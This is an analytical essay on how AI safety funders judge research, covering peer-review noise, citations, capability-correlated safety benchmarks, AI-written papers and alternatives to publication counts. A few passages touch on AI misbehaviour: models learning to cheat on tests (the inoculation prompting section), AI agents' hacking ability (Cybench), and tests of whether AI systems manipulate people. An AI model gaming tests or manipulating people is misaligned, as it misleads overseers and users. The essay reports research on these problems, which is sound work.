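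The programs should also check participants' research topics again after five years. Some fellows who chose a publishable project to secure an extension may have moved on to harder questions once they had a steady job, while others may have built a career on the first topic they happened to choose.

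## Whether acceptance and citations track value for safety

A publication count is useful to a safety funder only if conferences accept good research more often than bad and the research that reviewers consider good reduces the risk from AI. Both conditions would apply even if rewarding papers never changed which topics researchers chose.

### Two committees for the same papers

The 2014 experiment that Hendrycks and Woodside cited was the first of two at NeurIPS. That year's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers into two groups and had both judge the same set of about 170 papers, chosen at random from 1,678 submissions. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with a tenth of their 9,122 submissions. They assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to each of these papers, divided the reviewers at random into two committees, and told neither committee about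 the other.

The table combines results from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two sets of decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
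| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 49% for 2014 is lower than Hendrycks and Woodside's 57%. Their figure seems to assume the conference's overall acceptance rate, which was lower than the rate among the duplicated papers.

An acceptance does carry information. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper the first had rejected. Some of the disagreement was about papers that could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions that area chairs had marked as borderline, disagreement fell from 23% to 16%.

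Committees agreed even less about which papers were best than about which to accept. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A program that advertises a spotlight paper is therefore reporting a less repeatable judgment than an ordinary acceptance.

The NeurIPS experiment also showed that peer review does not always catch weak work, because a single committee can miss a serious error. When two committees reviewed the same paper, NeurIPS accepted it if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. Four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected because of such a flaw.

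Newer estimates are similar. Huang (2026, *The Review Lottery*) used public review scores to simulate second committees for ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of them. The method probably understates disagreement, since it gave 21.9% for the 2021 experiment when the actual figure was 26.6% (both excluding withdrawn papers). Huang found no robust sign that decisions had become noisier, although submissions to ICLR had grown 24-fold.

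One reviewer's opinion is also a poor predictor of another's. According to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, independent reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, on a logarithmic scale). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

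Review scores are only weakly related to citations among accepted papers, partly because conferences accept mostly high-scoring papers. The scores therefore vary too little to explain much of the variation in citations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports the same pattern in later data, with correlations among accepted papers of about 0.15 at ICLR and 0.09 to 0.10 at NeurIPS.

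Reviewers seem better at picking out highly cited papers when the sample includes papers they rejected. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) ranks 126 ICLR submissions by their human review scores. The top ten included five of the 13 most cited papers, where chance would give one. This is a good result, though the sample is small and leaves out most submissions that were never published or posted online.

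Finding papers that others will cite is different from finding papers that change a field's direction. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares about 22,000 accepted and rejected ICLR papers on a measure of how disruptive they were. The two groups had almost the same average score, and 10.3% of the rejected papers were in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. If this measure is sound, a safety funder hoping for new approaches would learn very little from acceptances.

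Authors may know more about the quality of their papers than reviewers do. At ICML 2023, 1,342 researchers ranked the several papers they had each submitted. Their rankings predicted citations over the next 16 months better than review scores did, according to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025). Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' first choice, though some would have come first by chance because an author with two papers must rank one first. ICML's 2026 chairs adopted the use of authors' rankings, and Agarwal and colleagues explain that area chairs look again at papers whose review scores differ sharply from those rankings. A mentorship program could easily ask its fellows to rank their own papers, as long as nobody's funding depended on the answer.

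Citation counts can be incomplete. For 123 papers in the *Comparative Evaluation* study, an earlier data collection showed 57% with no citations after 12 months, while a newer one showed 8% at the same cutoff. The earlier collection had missed citations to most of the papers it listed as uncited. Two programs' citation totals are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same database at about the same time.

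### What noise does to a small program

Suppose a program submits 20 papers, each with a 25% chance of acceptance. It would expect 5 acceptances, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 1.9. It would get 3 or fewer about 23% of the time, and 7 or more about 21% of the time. Two cohorts with 3 and 7 acceptances may therefore have written equally good papers. Two such cohorts would differ by at least four acceptances about one time in five.

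The 2021 experiment lets us estimate how much of this variation comes from reviewers. If a paper has a probability p of acceptance, two committees disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). Disagreement averaged 23%, so p(1 − p) averaged 0.115, and the number accepted out of 20 papers has a variance of 20 × 0.115, or 2.3. If a program sent the same 20 papers to many sets of reviewers, its count would have a standard deviation of about 1.5. Most of the variation comes from reviewers, and the rest comes from which papers the program happens to produce that year.

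A funder would need hundreds of submissions to distinguish a real improvement from this noise. Suppose a program improved enough to raise its papers' chance of acceptance from 25% to 35%. The funder would need about 330 submissions from before the change and 330 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. By comparison, MATS has reported just over 220 papers in its entire history.

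Resubmitting rejected papers also raises the count. A paper with a 25% chance of acceptance at each of three conferences has a 58% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions are independent, and a somewhat lower chance in practice because committees partly agree. Of the rejected 2014 papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, at least 61 later appeared at ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS. A doctoral student can keep resubmitting for years, but a fellow who has taken a job may not bother, so a program's count can depend on what its fellows do after they leave.

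Cortes and Lawrence warned that the number of papers at top conferences was becoming a proxy for the quality of individual researchers. They thought inconsistent reviewing would distort this measure most for people early in their careers, who have had little time to build a record. Most applicants to mentorship programs are in that position. A fellow who submits two papers, each with a 25% chance of acceptance, has a 56% chance that neither is accepted.

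Noise in peer review matters less in a large program because lucky and unlucky decisions tend to cancel out. But if reviewers' preferences differ from what reduces risk, collecting more papers doesn't correct for the difference.

### What reviewers are judging

NeurIPS asked its 2014 reviewers to consider a paper's quality, clarity, originality and significance. Significance included whether others were likely to use or build on the ideas, but not whether doing so would make AI safer, so a method for training models faster could get full marks.

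In 2021, reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. Among the duplicated papers, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Ethical concerns cover more than AI risk, so this is indirect evidence, but it suggests that adding a question to the review form wouldn't be enough on its own to get reliable judgments about safety.

A rough calculation shows why the link between reviewers' shared opinion of a paper and its safety value could matter more than the noise in their scores. The two committees' average scores in 2021 had a correlation of 0.59. If each score is the shared opinion plus independent noise, one committee's score has a correlation of √0.59, or about 0.77, with the shared opinion. Suppose the shared opinion has a correlation of 0.3 with safety value, a number invented for illustration. If that is the only connection between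 scores and safety, a score's correlation with safety value is 0.77 × 0.3, or 0.23. Removing all the noise would raise it only to 0.3. Cortes and Lawrence similarly noted that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references.

Acceptance also depends on a paper's topic. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Among 2026 papers with a score near 5, the chance of acceptance typically differed by about 6 percentage points between two topics. Area chairs may have known something that the scores didn't reflect, so these gaps don't prove unfairness.

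ICLR accepted papers on newly popular topics at a higher rate than papers on established ones, but the gap narrowed within a year. In 2025, it accepted 40.5% of papers on ten fast-growing topics and 27.5% on ten established topics that had stopped growing much. In 2026, the figures were 32.5% and 24.6%. One of the fast-growing topics was how to stop language models from making things up, which a safety program might well fund. ICLR accepted 41% of 39 papers on that topic in 2025 and 29% of 108 in 2026. A program specializing in it could have lost almost a third of its acceptances without doing worse research, though Xu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the quality of submissions had changed.

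### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Safety researchers often publish by showing that a method improves a model's score on a safety benchmark. Such a paper can impress reviewers and still add little to safety if any more capable model would have scored better too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested how common this problem was. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

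They first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general capability. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, put the results on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation in the results, and each model's value on it became its capability score.

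They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. In the table, 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative number means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What a good score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 89% |
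| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would like | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions for different social groups | 33% |
| HarmBench, with an automated attack called GCG | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
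| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, TruthfulQA tests general capability about as well as the benchmarks designed to do so. About half of the safety benchmarks had this problem of tracking general capability.

Suppose a researcher trains a model on cleaner data and its TruthfulQA score rises from 50% to 60%. Reviewers see a clear gain on a well-known test of truthfulness and accept the paper. But the model's developer was already going to build a larger model, which would probably have made the same gain. A safety program that paid for the work could report a NeurIPS paper on truthfulness, even though its money had changed very little.

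The choice of metric can cause the same confusion. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model always states confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, its Brier score is:

(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy scores 0.24, while one with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a much better (lower) score because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only a 20.1% correlation between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone.

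Ren and colleagues also described how funding can encourage safetywashing, since researchers may present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. People also tend to treat anything by a well-known safety team as safety research. A safety program does the same with its fellows' work if it includes every paper they write in its publication count.

#### Objections to the method

The correlations compare different models, but many safety papers compare methods on one model. If a method makes a given model more truthful without making it more capable, a high correlation across models is no reason to dismiss the result. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that researchers could agree to hold the model constant, but thought such norms tend to break down once a benchmark becomes popular. A funder could still require its own grantees to hold the model constant.

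Some of the benchmarks are also odd choices. Researchers use QuALITY's questions to study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that know more than their supervisors. An experiment might test whether a person who hasn't read a text can reach the right answer by listening to two AI systems argue about it. The result depends on both the supervision method and the models' reading ability. Ren and colleagues correlated only reading ability with capability. Their results are good evidence against using QuALITY scores to measure progress on oversight, but they don't show that oversight research is capability research.

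A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues pointed out. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. The estimates are also imprecise, because they come from only 26 models. The correlation for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the answer they prefer, was 62%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

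The results may also be out of date. Ren and colleagues thought some older robustness tests had measured something distinct from general ability in earlier models but had since become hard to distinguish from it. The same could have happened to benchmarks that looked distinct in 2024, because the models in the study were far weaker than those of 2026. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks to test.

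Some people would object that safety gained through capability still counts, since a model that makes fewer mistakes causes fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues replied that more capable models can also do more damage when misused, as the WMDP result suggests. They advised safety researchers to focus on problems that will remain as models improve.

Ren and colleagues went further and said that alignment theory, in which researchers reason from possible disasters back to research problems, is counterproductive as a guide for safety research. Their data show that arguments are a poor way to predict which benchmarks will track capability. That doesn't support the stronger conclusion, because theorists like Wentworth work mostly on problems that have no benchmark.

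Researchers could test more directly whether acceptance tracks safety value by having experts rate papers without knowing where they had appeared, then comparing the ratings with conference decisions. The experts would disagree as well. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, even co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better. Each paper would need several raters, preferably with different views about which risks matter.

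### Papers written with AI

AI tools have made papers much easier to write. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026) reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announced new limits for arXiv. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over those two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

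Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, and rejected papers count toward the limit. Boboris called the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still rose another 4% in October to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though they might have risen further without the cap.

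The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. telescoper (2026), an academic blogger, expected large collaborations to get around it by having members take turns submitting. A mentorship program wouldn't need to arrange this, because its fellows could each submit their own papers. If each of MATS's 120 fellows submitted two, they could post 240 in a month, more than MATS has reported since it began.

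arXiv also bans authors for a year if they leave in signs of unchecked AI output, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes. After that, they need acceptance from a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can post again, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. This catches careless authors, but a careful one can use AI to turn one project into three papers without leaving any trace.

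Peer review is a weaker defense against such papers than it seems, because decisions are noisy enough that authors can make up for lower quality by submitting more papers. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected still had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. Three such papers would average 0.45 acceptances, almost as many as the 0.49 for one paper that the first committee had accepted. Few people could exploit this when each paper took months to write. An author who can now write three weak papers in the time one good paper used to take loses very little by doing so, at least if a funder counts only acceptances.

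Some of the growth is substantive. Avasthi, who opposes arXiv's limit, argues that AI tools let researchers get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that the limit makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. If so, some programs are publishing more because they are learning more. A publication count doesn't show whether a program is learning more or has only sped up its writing.

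It is also hard to say how much of a conference's program AI has written. The AI-detection company Pangram analyzed 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and classified 9% as more than half AI-written and 61% as mostly or entirely human-written, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). These figures cover all submissions, so they don't show whether AI-written papers were accepted more or less often than others. They are also now a year old and rely on software that can make mistakes.

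Pangram found more AI use in the reviews, classifying 21% as fully AI-generated and more than half as showing some sign of it. ICML's 2026 rules allowed reviewers to use language models within limits if the authors agreed. If many reviewers rely on the same few models, separate committees may agree more often simply because the same models influenced their reviews. A repeat of the 2021 experiment could then show more consistent decisions even if reviewers had become no better at recognizing good research.

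## Whether other measures of success do better

A funder that stops counting papers still has to decide which grants to renew. It could ask experts to rate the work, follow trainees' careers, check whether companies and governments use the results, or reassess grants after several years. These measures also have errors and costs, and funders have published little about how large they are.

### Ratings by mentors and reviewers

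MATS asks mentors to rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, an unsigned May 2026 MATS analysis of its own data, tested whether these are four separate judgments. A single combination of the ratings accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in each of four cohorts, compared with the roughly 25% expected if the ratings were unrelated. This implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between any two ratings, so a mentor who thinks highly of a fellow's technical skill usually thinks highly of their commitment too.

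MATS called this a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every specific judgment. But the ratings would also be correlated if fellows who know more about safety do better research. To separate these explanations, MATS would need different people to rate the same fellow on different qualities without conferring.

Mentors' ratings also seem to reflect at least one distinction beyond a general impression, though MATS warned against reading much into it. A second combination of the ratings accounted for another 21% to 23% of the variation in every cohort. If the ratings had reflected only a general impression, each of the three combinations after the first would have accounted for about 10% to 13%.

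A bigger problem for donors is that the average rating barely changes. It was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts. MATS took this as a sign that quality depends more on who applies than on how it selects them. Mentors may also judge fellows against others they have worked with recently, in which case the average would stay the same even if the program improved. And if a program's funding depended on these ratings, mentors could easily raise them.

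Fellows also write a research plan during the program, and reviewers score it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* uses rank correlation to compare these scores with mentor ratings and later publications. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put people in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| Cohort | Plan score and mentor rating | Plan score and having published | Plan score and number of publications |
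|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The low figures may be due to noise. Each comparison with mentor ratings covers 72 to 98 fellows, so a correlation could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. Even a fall as large as the one from 0.23 to 0.06 would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time if the underlying correlation had not changed.

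Another explanation is that a plan's promise for reducing risk has little to do with how well a fellow carries out research or how much they publish. MATS changed its scoring criteria between cohorts, and scores based on the broadest set, used for cohort 9, correlated least with mentor ratings. If this explanation is right, the low correlations are good news, because a funder could learn something from plan scores that they couldn't learn from mentors or papers.

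Nobody can choose between these explanations without knowing how repeatable the scores are. If each measure contains independent error, the correlation between them is roughly:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ is the correlation between two independent scores for the same plan, and r₂ is the same for mentor ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r₁ is 0.3 and r₂ is 0.5. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.23, the figure for cohort 7. So reviewers and mentors might broadly agree about what good work is but measure it badly, or they might accurately measure two different things.

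MATS could test this by giving each plan to two separate panels. If the panels agreed with each other but not with the mentors, their scores would reflect something that the mentors miss, though not necessarily a reduction in risk. The publication figures can't settle the question, especially for cohort 9, in which only about one fellow in seven had published.

MATS concluded that mentor ratings were "the cleaner instrument" for judging whether a fellow did well, but that the plans were still worth writing. It can't get the same information sooner from applications. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentor ratings in three cohorts. Those figures are probably too high, because MATS tested its models on the same fellows it had used to build them.

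Outside experts have less reason than mentors to be generous, but they need more time to understand the work. *Readership Data and Research Impact* (2019) describes peer review as slow and expensive, yet often the most credible single source of evidence about academic research. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) recommends combining peer review with metrics in most cases, in a framework designed for the task.

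### Jobs and new organizations

Training programs exist largely to bring people into the field, so counting the participants who get jobs in it measures success more directly than counting papers. But it is hard to work out how many of those participants would have joined the field anyway.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* studied a program in which small teams spend a few weeks on a project with a mentor. It traced 101 participants from three camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety only after attending, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. It then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

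From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. With only eight cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 4% to 15%. They put the cost of each new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, or $6,000 to $60,000 at the extremes.

Four of the 24 participants who replied to a survey (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is twice the rate that Arb Research found by tracing careers, and a program that relied on its survey could have advertised it. If nobody else among the 249 participants would have said the same, the true share was 1.6%.

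But Arb Research still identified new researchers by their publications, so it would have missed someone who joined a safety team and published nothing. It also found the quality of research too hard to judge and instead used "simpler (though flawed) metrics such as number of publications". The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, and Arb Research disclosed that its directors were alumni of the camp.

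A job at an AI company is especially hard to interpret. A fellow who joins a company's safety team may find a dangerous flaw in its next model. They may also make the model easier to sell, or fill a post that an equally good candidate would have taken. Recording the team as well as the employer helps identify people in capabilities research, such as the two early MATS alumni who joined Anthropic's pretraining team, but it helps less with people whose safety methods also make models more useful.

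Job figures also depend on how a program classifies employers. In the table of results from its 2025 alumni survey, MATS put about 95% of 106 respondents at AI safety organizations and about 81% at frontier AI companies, so most respondents must be counted in both. Its written summary gives 50% to 80% or more for safety organizations. A donor who compares two programs on such figures might only be comparing the programs' definitions.

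New organizations are easier to verify. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, though there must be fewer startups than founders because several founders can share one. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds, argues that organizations are now scarcer than trained people. If so, one successful founder may be worth more to the field than several successful job applicants.

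Anyone can register a company, so a count of new organizations means little without evidence that they last. Money from other funders is one sign. Follow-on projects from AI Safety Camp raised about $600,000 in outside grants, with a median of $20,000 in initial funding among those that got any. Outside funding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few funders supply most of the field's money and often know the same people.

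### Use by companies and governments

A project has had an outcome when a company or government uses its results. One well-documented case began with a grant of $2,937,000 to Stanford University. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*, the grant was for a test of AI agents' hacking abilities, and it followed a call for proposals for tests of this general kind.

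*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges Open Philanthropy, presents a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In each task, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a secret string of text. Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The best of the eight AI models they tested solved 17.5% of the tasks. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

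Four months after the paper came out, the US government's AI Safety Institute used Cybench to test OpenAI's o1 before the model's release (US AISI, 2024). This was before the paper's conference publication, which the reference list of *CWE-bench* (2026) gives as ICLR 2025. Zhang told Stanford Law School that adoption had been the goal from the first day (*Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*).

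A funder who counted papers would record Cybench as one ICLR acceptance. If the whole grant went into that paper, the paper cost about 25 times the earlier estimate for a MATS paper. Cybench would look like a very poor investment by that standard, though it is one of the few projects that can be traced from a grant to a government test.

The use of a benchmark in safety testing doesn't show that it lowered risk. US AISI's test of o1 could have reduced risk only if a worrying score would have led someone to delay or restrict the model. A developer may also run a hacking test either to look for danger or to improve its agents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that releasing Cybench might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. Counting citations in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, wouldn't separate these uses.

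Benchmarks can also become outdated quickly. Zhang and colleagues intended Cybench to stay relevant "for years to come", but Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's model Mythos has completed every task. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to be hard for years are "saturated in months". A funder who checked for adoption too late might find that everyone had stopped using a test that had been valuable for a year.

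#### A method that a company adopted

Inoculation prompting is a training technique with links to several programs. It applies when a developer has to train a model on examples that include cheating, such as code written only to pass a test. The developer adds an instruction to cheat to the training examples. The model learns to cheat when asked, and is less likely to pick up a general habit of cheating. The instruction is absent when people use the model.

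Tan, Woodruff and colleagues developed a version of this method in what MATS lists as the work of one of its fellows. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic's fellowship and from MATS, Redwood Research and elsewhere, found that the method worked in four settings without much loss of the abilities they wanted. Anthropic has since started using it to train Claude.

It is hard to say which program should get the credit. Two members of Wichers's team, Fabien Roger and Alex Mallen, were among the eight people whom Arb Research thought AI Safety Camp had plausibly brought into the field. If that is right, some of the camp's value appeared years later, in a paper that the camp's publication count would leave out. Three programs could reasonably claim the same success, so a donor who added up their claims would count it three times.

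Adoption of a method doesn't prove that it works for the reason people think. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* explains that a model may learn to link a behavior to the exact wording of a training prompt. The behavior then becomes rarer without that prompt, whatever the prompt said. Behavior the developer wanted to keep can become rarer in the same way. Rewording the prompts during training reduced this effect, so some of the benefit of inoculation prompting in earlier experiments may have come from it.

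ICLR accepted Tan and colleagues' paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, so a count of main-conference papers would have included both of these projects, though it would have given them too little weight. Cases without a paper are much harder for outsiders to trace, so they may be common too.

Some projects aim to influence rules instead. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, described grants to FAR.AI and Apart Research to test whether AI systems manipulate people. The EU AI Office needed such tests to enforce its standards. Founders Pledge also reported that Gemini's compliance with requests on the topics tested had fallen by more than 50 percentage points. The result is unusually concrete, but it comes from a funder describing work it had chosen to support.

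Rewarding adoption would also skew researchers' choice of topics. Companies readily adopt methods that make their products better behaved, but have little reason to act on a finding that they should delay a release. The Harvard proof about watermarks, described earlier, contains nothing a company could install. Researchers who needed companies to adopt their work to renew their grants would have reason to avoid such topics, much as researchers who need their papers accepted avoid topics that reviewers dislike.

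### Reviewing old grants

A funder can wait a few years and then have someone independent assess what each grant achieved. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) did this for 23 grants totaling $803,650 from two rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported small and speculative projects. At least two years after the grants, he searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and compared what he found with what he would have expected.

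| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met expectations. If all six grants with little information also met them, the share would be 74%. Sempere at first took a lack of public information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. Like publication counts, a quick review can therefore favor people who put their work online.

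The verdicts are also relative to expectations, so a grant that promised little could be rated highly. Sempere gave one of the best ratings, more successful than expected, to a grant for Robert Miles, whose videos on AI safety rose from an average of about 20,000 views to 107,000. But Sempere noted that the real question was whether the videos led to new researchers, donations or wider social change.

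He kept most of the individual verdicts private, though he shared them with some of the fund's managers. He worried that publicly calling a project a failure would hurt grantees who had taken a reasonable risk, and that he might be wrong about them. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the verdicts. But publishing them might push future applicants toward projects that are unlikely to fail, which is what critics fear publication counts do.

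A small sample can also mislead reviewers if a few grants produce most of the value. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, and EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. The old fund made more than 820 grants. If the best 1% of them produced most of the value, a random sample of 23 would have a 79% chance of including none of them, and a reviewer would conclude that the fund had achieved much less than it had. Letting the fund nominate its best grants would solve that problem but make it easy to hide the failures.

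Donors can instead evaluate the people who choose the grants. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, explains in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on the fund for its own recommendations. This takes much less work than investigating hundreds of projects, but donors learn more about how well the grantmakers reason than about what their grants achieved.

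Neither approach offers the certainty that donors may be used to from global health. One commenter on *Review of past grants*, which questioned a $100,000 grant for a video game, urged donors not to expect analysis as rigorous as that of the charity evaluator GiveWell, saying that such analysis doesn't exist for work on the long-term future. Sempere's review at least shows that a modest effort can identify some clear successes and failures, and he was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had done such a review before.

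### The San Francisco Declaration and narrative CVs

People in other sciences have tried to change how funders judge researchers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012, recommends that funders and employers not use a journal's average citations to judge an individual article or researcher. It also recommends that they consider other outputs, such as software and data, and influence on policy.

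The Declaration's reasoning counts against treating an AI safety paper as good because NeurIPS accepted it. A funder could still use some metrics, such as how often others have cited the paper.

A narrative CV asks applicants to describe what they have contributed and relies less on a list of publications. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, offers applicants a template called the *Résumé for Research and Innovation (R4RI)*, which is meant to show a wider range of skills and experience. A safety researcher could use it to explain how a negative result stopped a company from relying on a faulty method.

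British universities and funders have studied how narrative CVs work. Adams, Casci and colleagues (2021) gathered feedback from CV writers and review panels at the University of Glasgow. Sheffield Hallam University's *What is a narrative CV / R4RI?* describes a trial in two of the university's 2023 funding schemes and a later evaluation of how staff found writing the CVs and how useful the training was. The university now asks some academics to submit a narrative CV every year. *Résumé for Research and Innovation (R4RI)-like Narrative CV* (2023), by the Joint Funders Group and Alternative Uses Group, provides a common set of survey questions to make such evidence easier to compare.

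Feedback can show whether people find the format fair or burdensome, but not whether it helps panels choose better researchers. To find that out, a funder could collect both kinds of CV from every applicant, give each kind to a separate panel, and later compare how the panels' choices turned out.

Narrative CVs take a long time to read. Ioppolo, Hampton and Abel note that metrics are widely used to screen large numbers of applications, even though they may not capture research quality. If MATS staff spent ten minutes on a narrative CV from each of its 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, they would need about 370 hours. Narratives also favor good writers, and anyone can now get help from a language model. In the May 2026 analysis, MATS's reviewers already tended to mark down applications with more AI-written text, whether or not they meant to.

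### How the measures compare

No safety funder has published a test of these measures side by side, so the comparison below is a rough judgment.

| Measure | Speed | Cost | Closeness to lower risk | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication count | Months | Very low | Distant | Easy, by splitting or resubmitting papers |
| Mentor ratings | End of program | Low | Depends on the mentor's judgment | Very easy if funding depends on them |
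| Scores for research plans | During program | Moderate | Close in intention, but untested | Moderate, through persuasive writing |
| Jobs | Months to years | Low to moderate | Fairly close for training programs, unclear at AI companies | Easy, by widening the definition |
| New organizations | A year or more | Low | Depends on what they do | Easy unless they must survive or raise money |
| Use by others | Months to years | Moderate | Close | Harder, but favors what companies want |
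| Review of old grants | Two years or more | High | Closest | Hard if the reviewer picks the grants |
| Narrative CVs | At application | High in reading time | Depends on the panel | Easy for skilled writers |

The slower measures come too late for most renewal decisions, but a funder could use them to check the faster ones. Each year it might pay three outside experts to review each of 20 grants that ended two years earlier, to see whether the grants with the most papers were also the ones the experts valued. The Alignment Journal pays $600 for a standard review returned a week early. At that rate the reviews would cost $36,000, or about 1% of Open Philanthropy's $3.4 million grant to MATS, and they would still be fairly cheap at five times the price.
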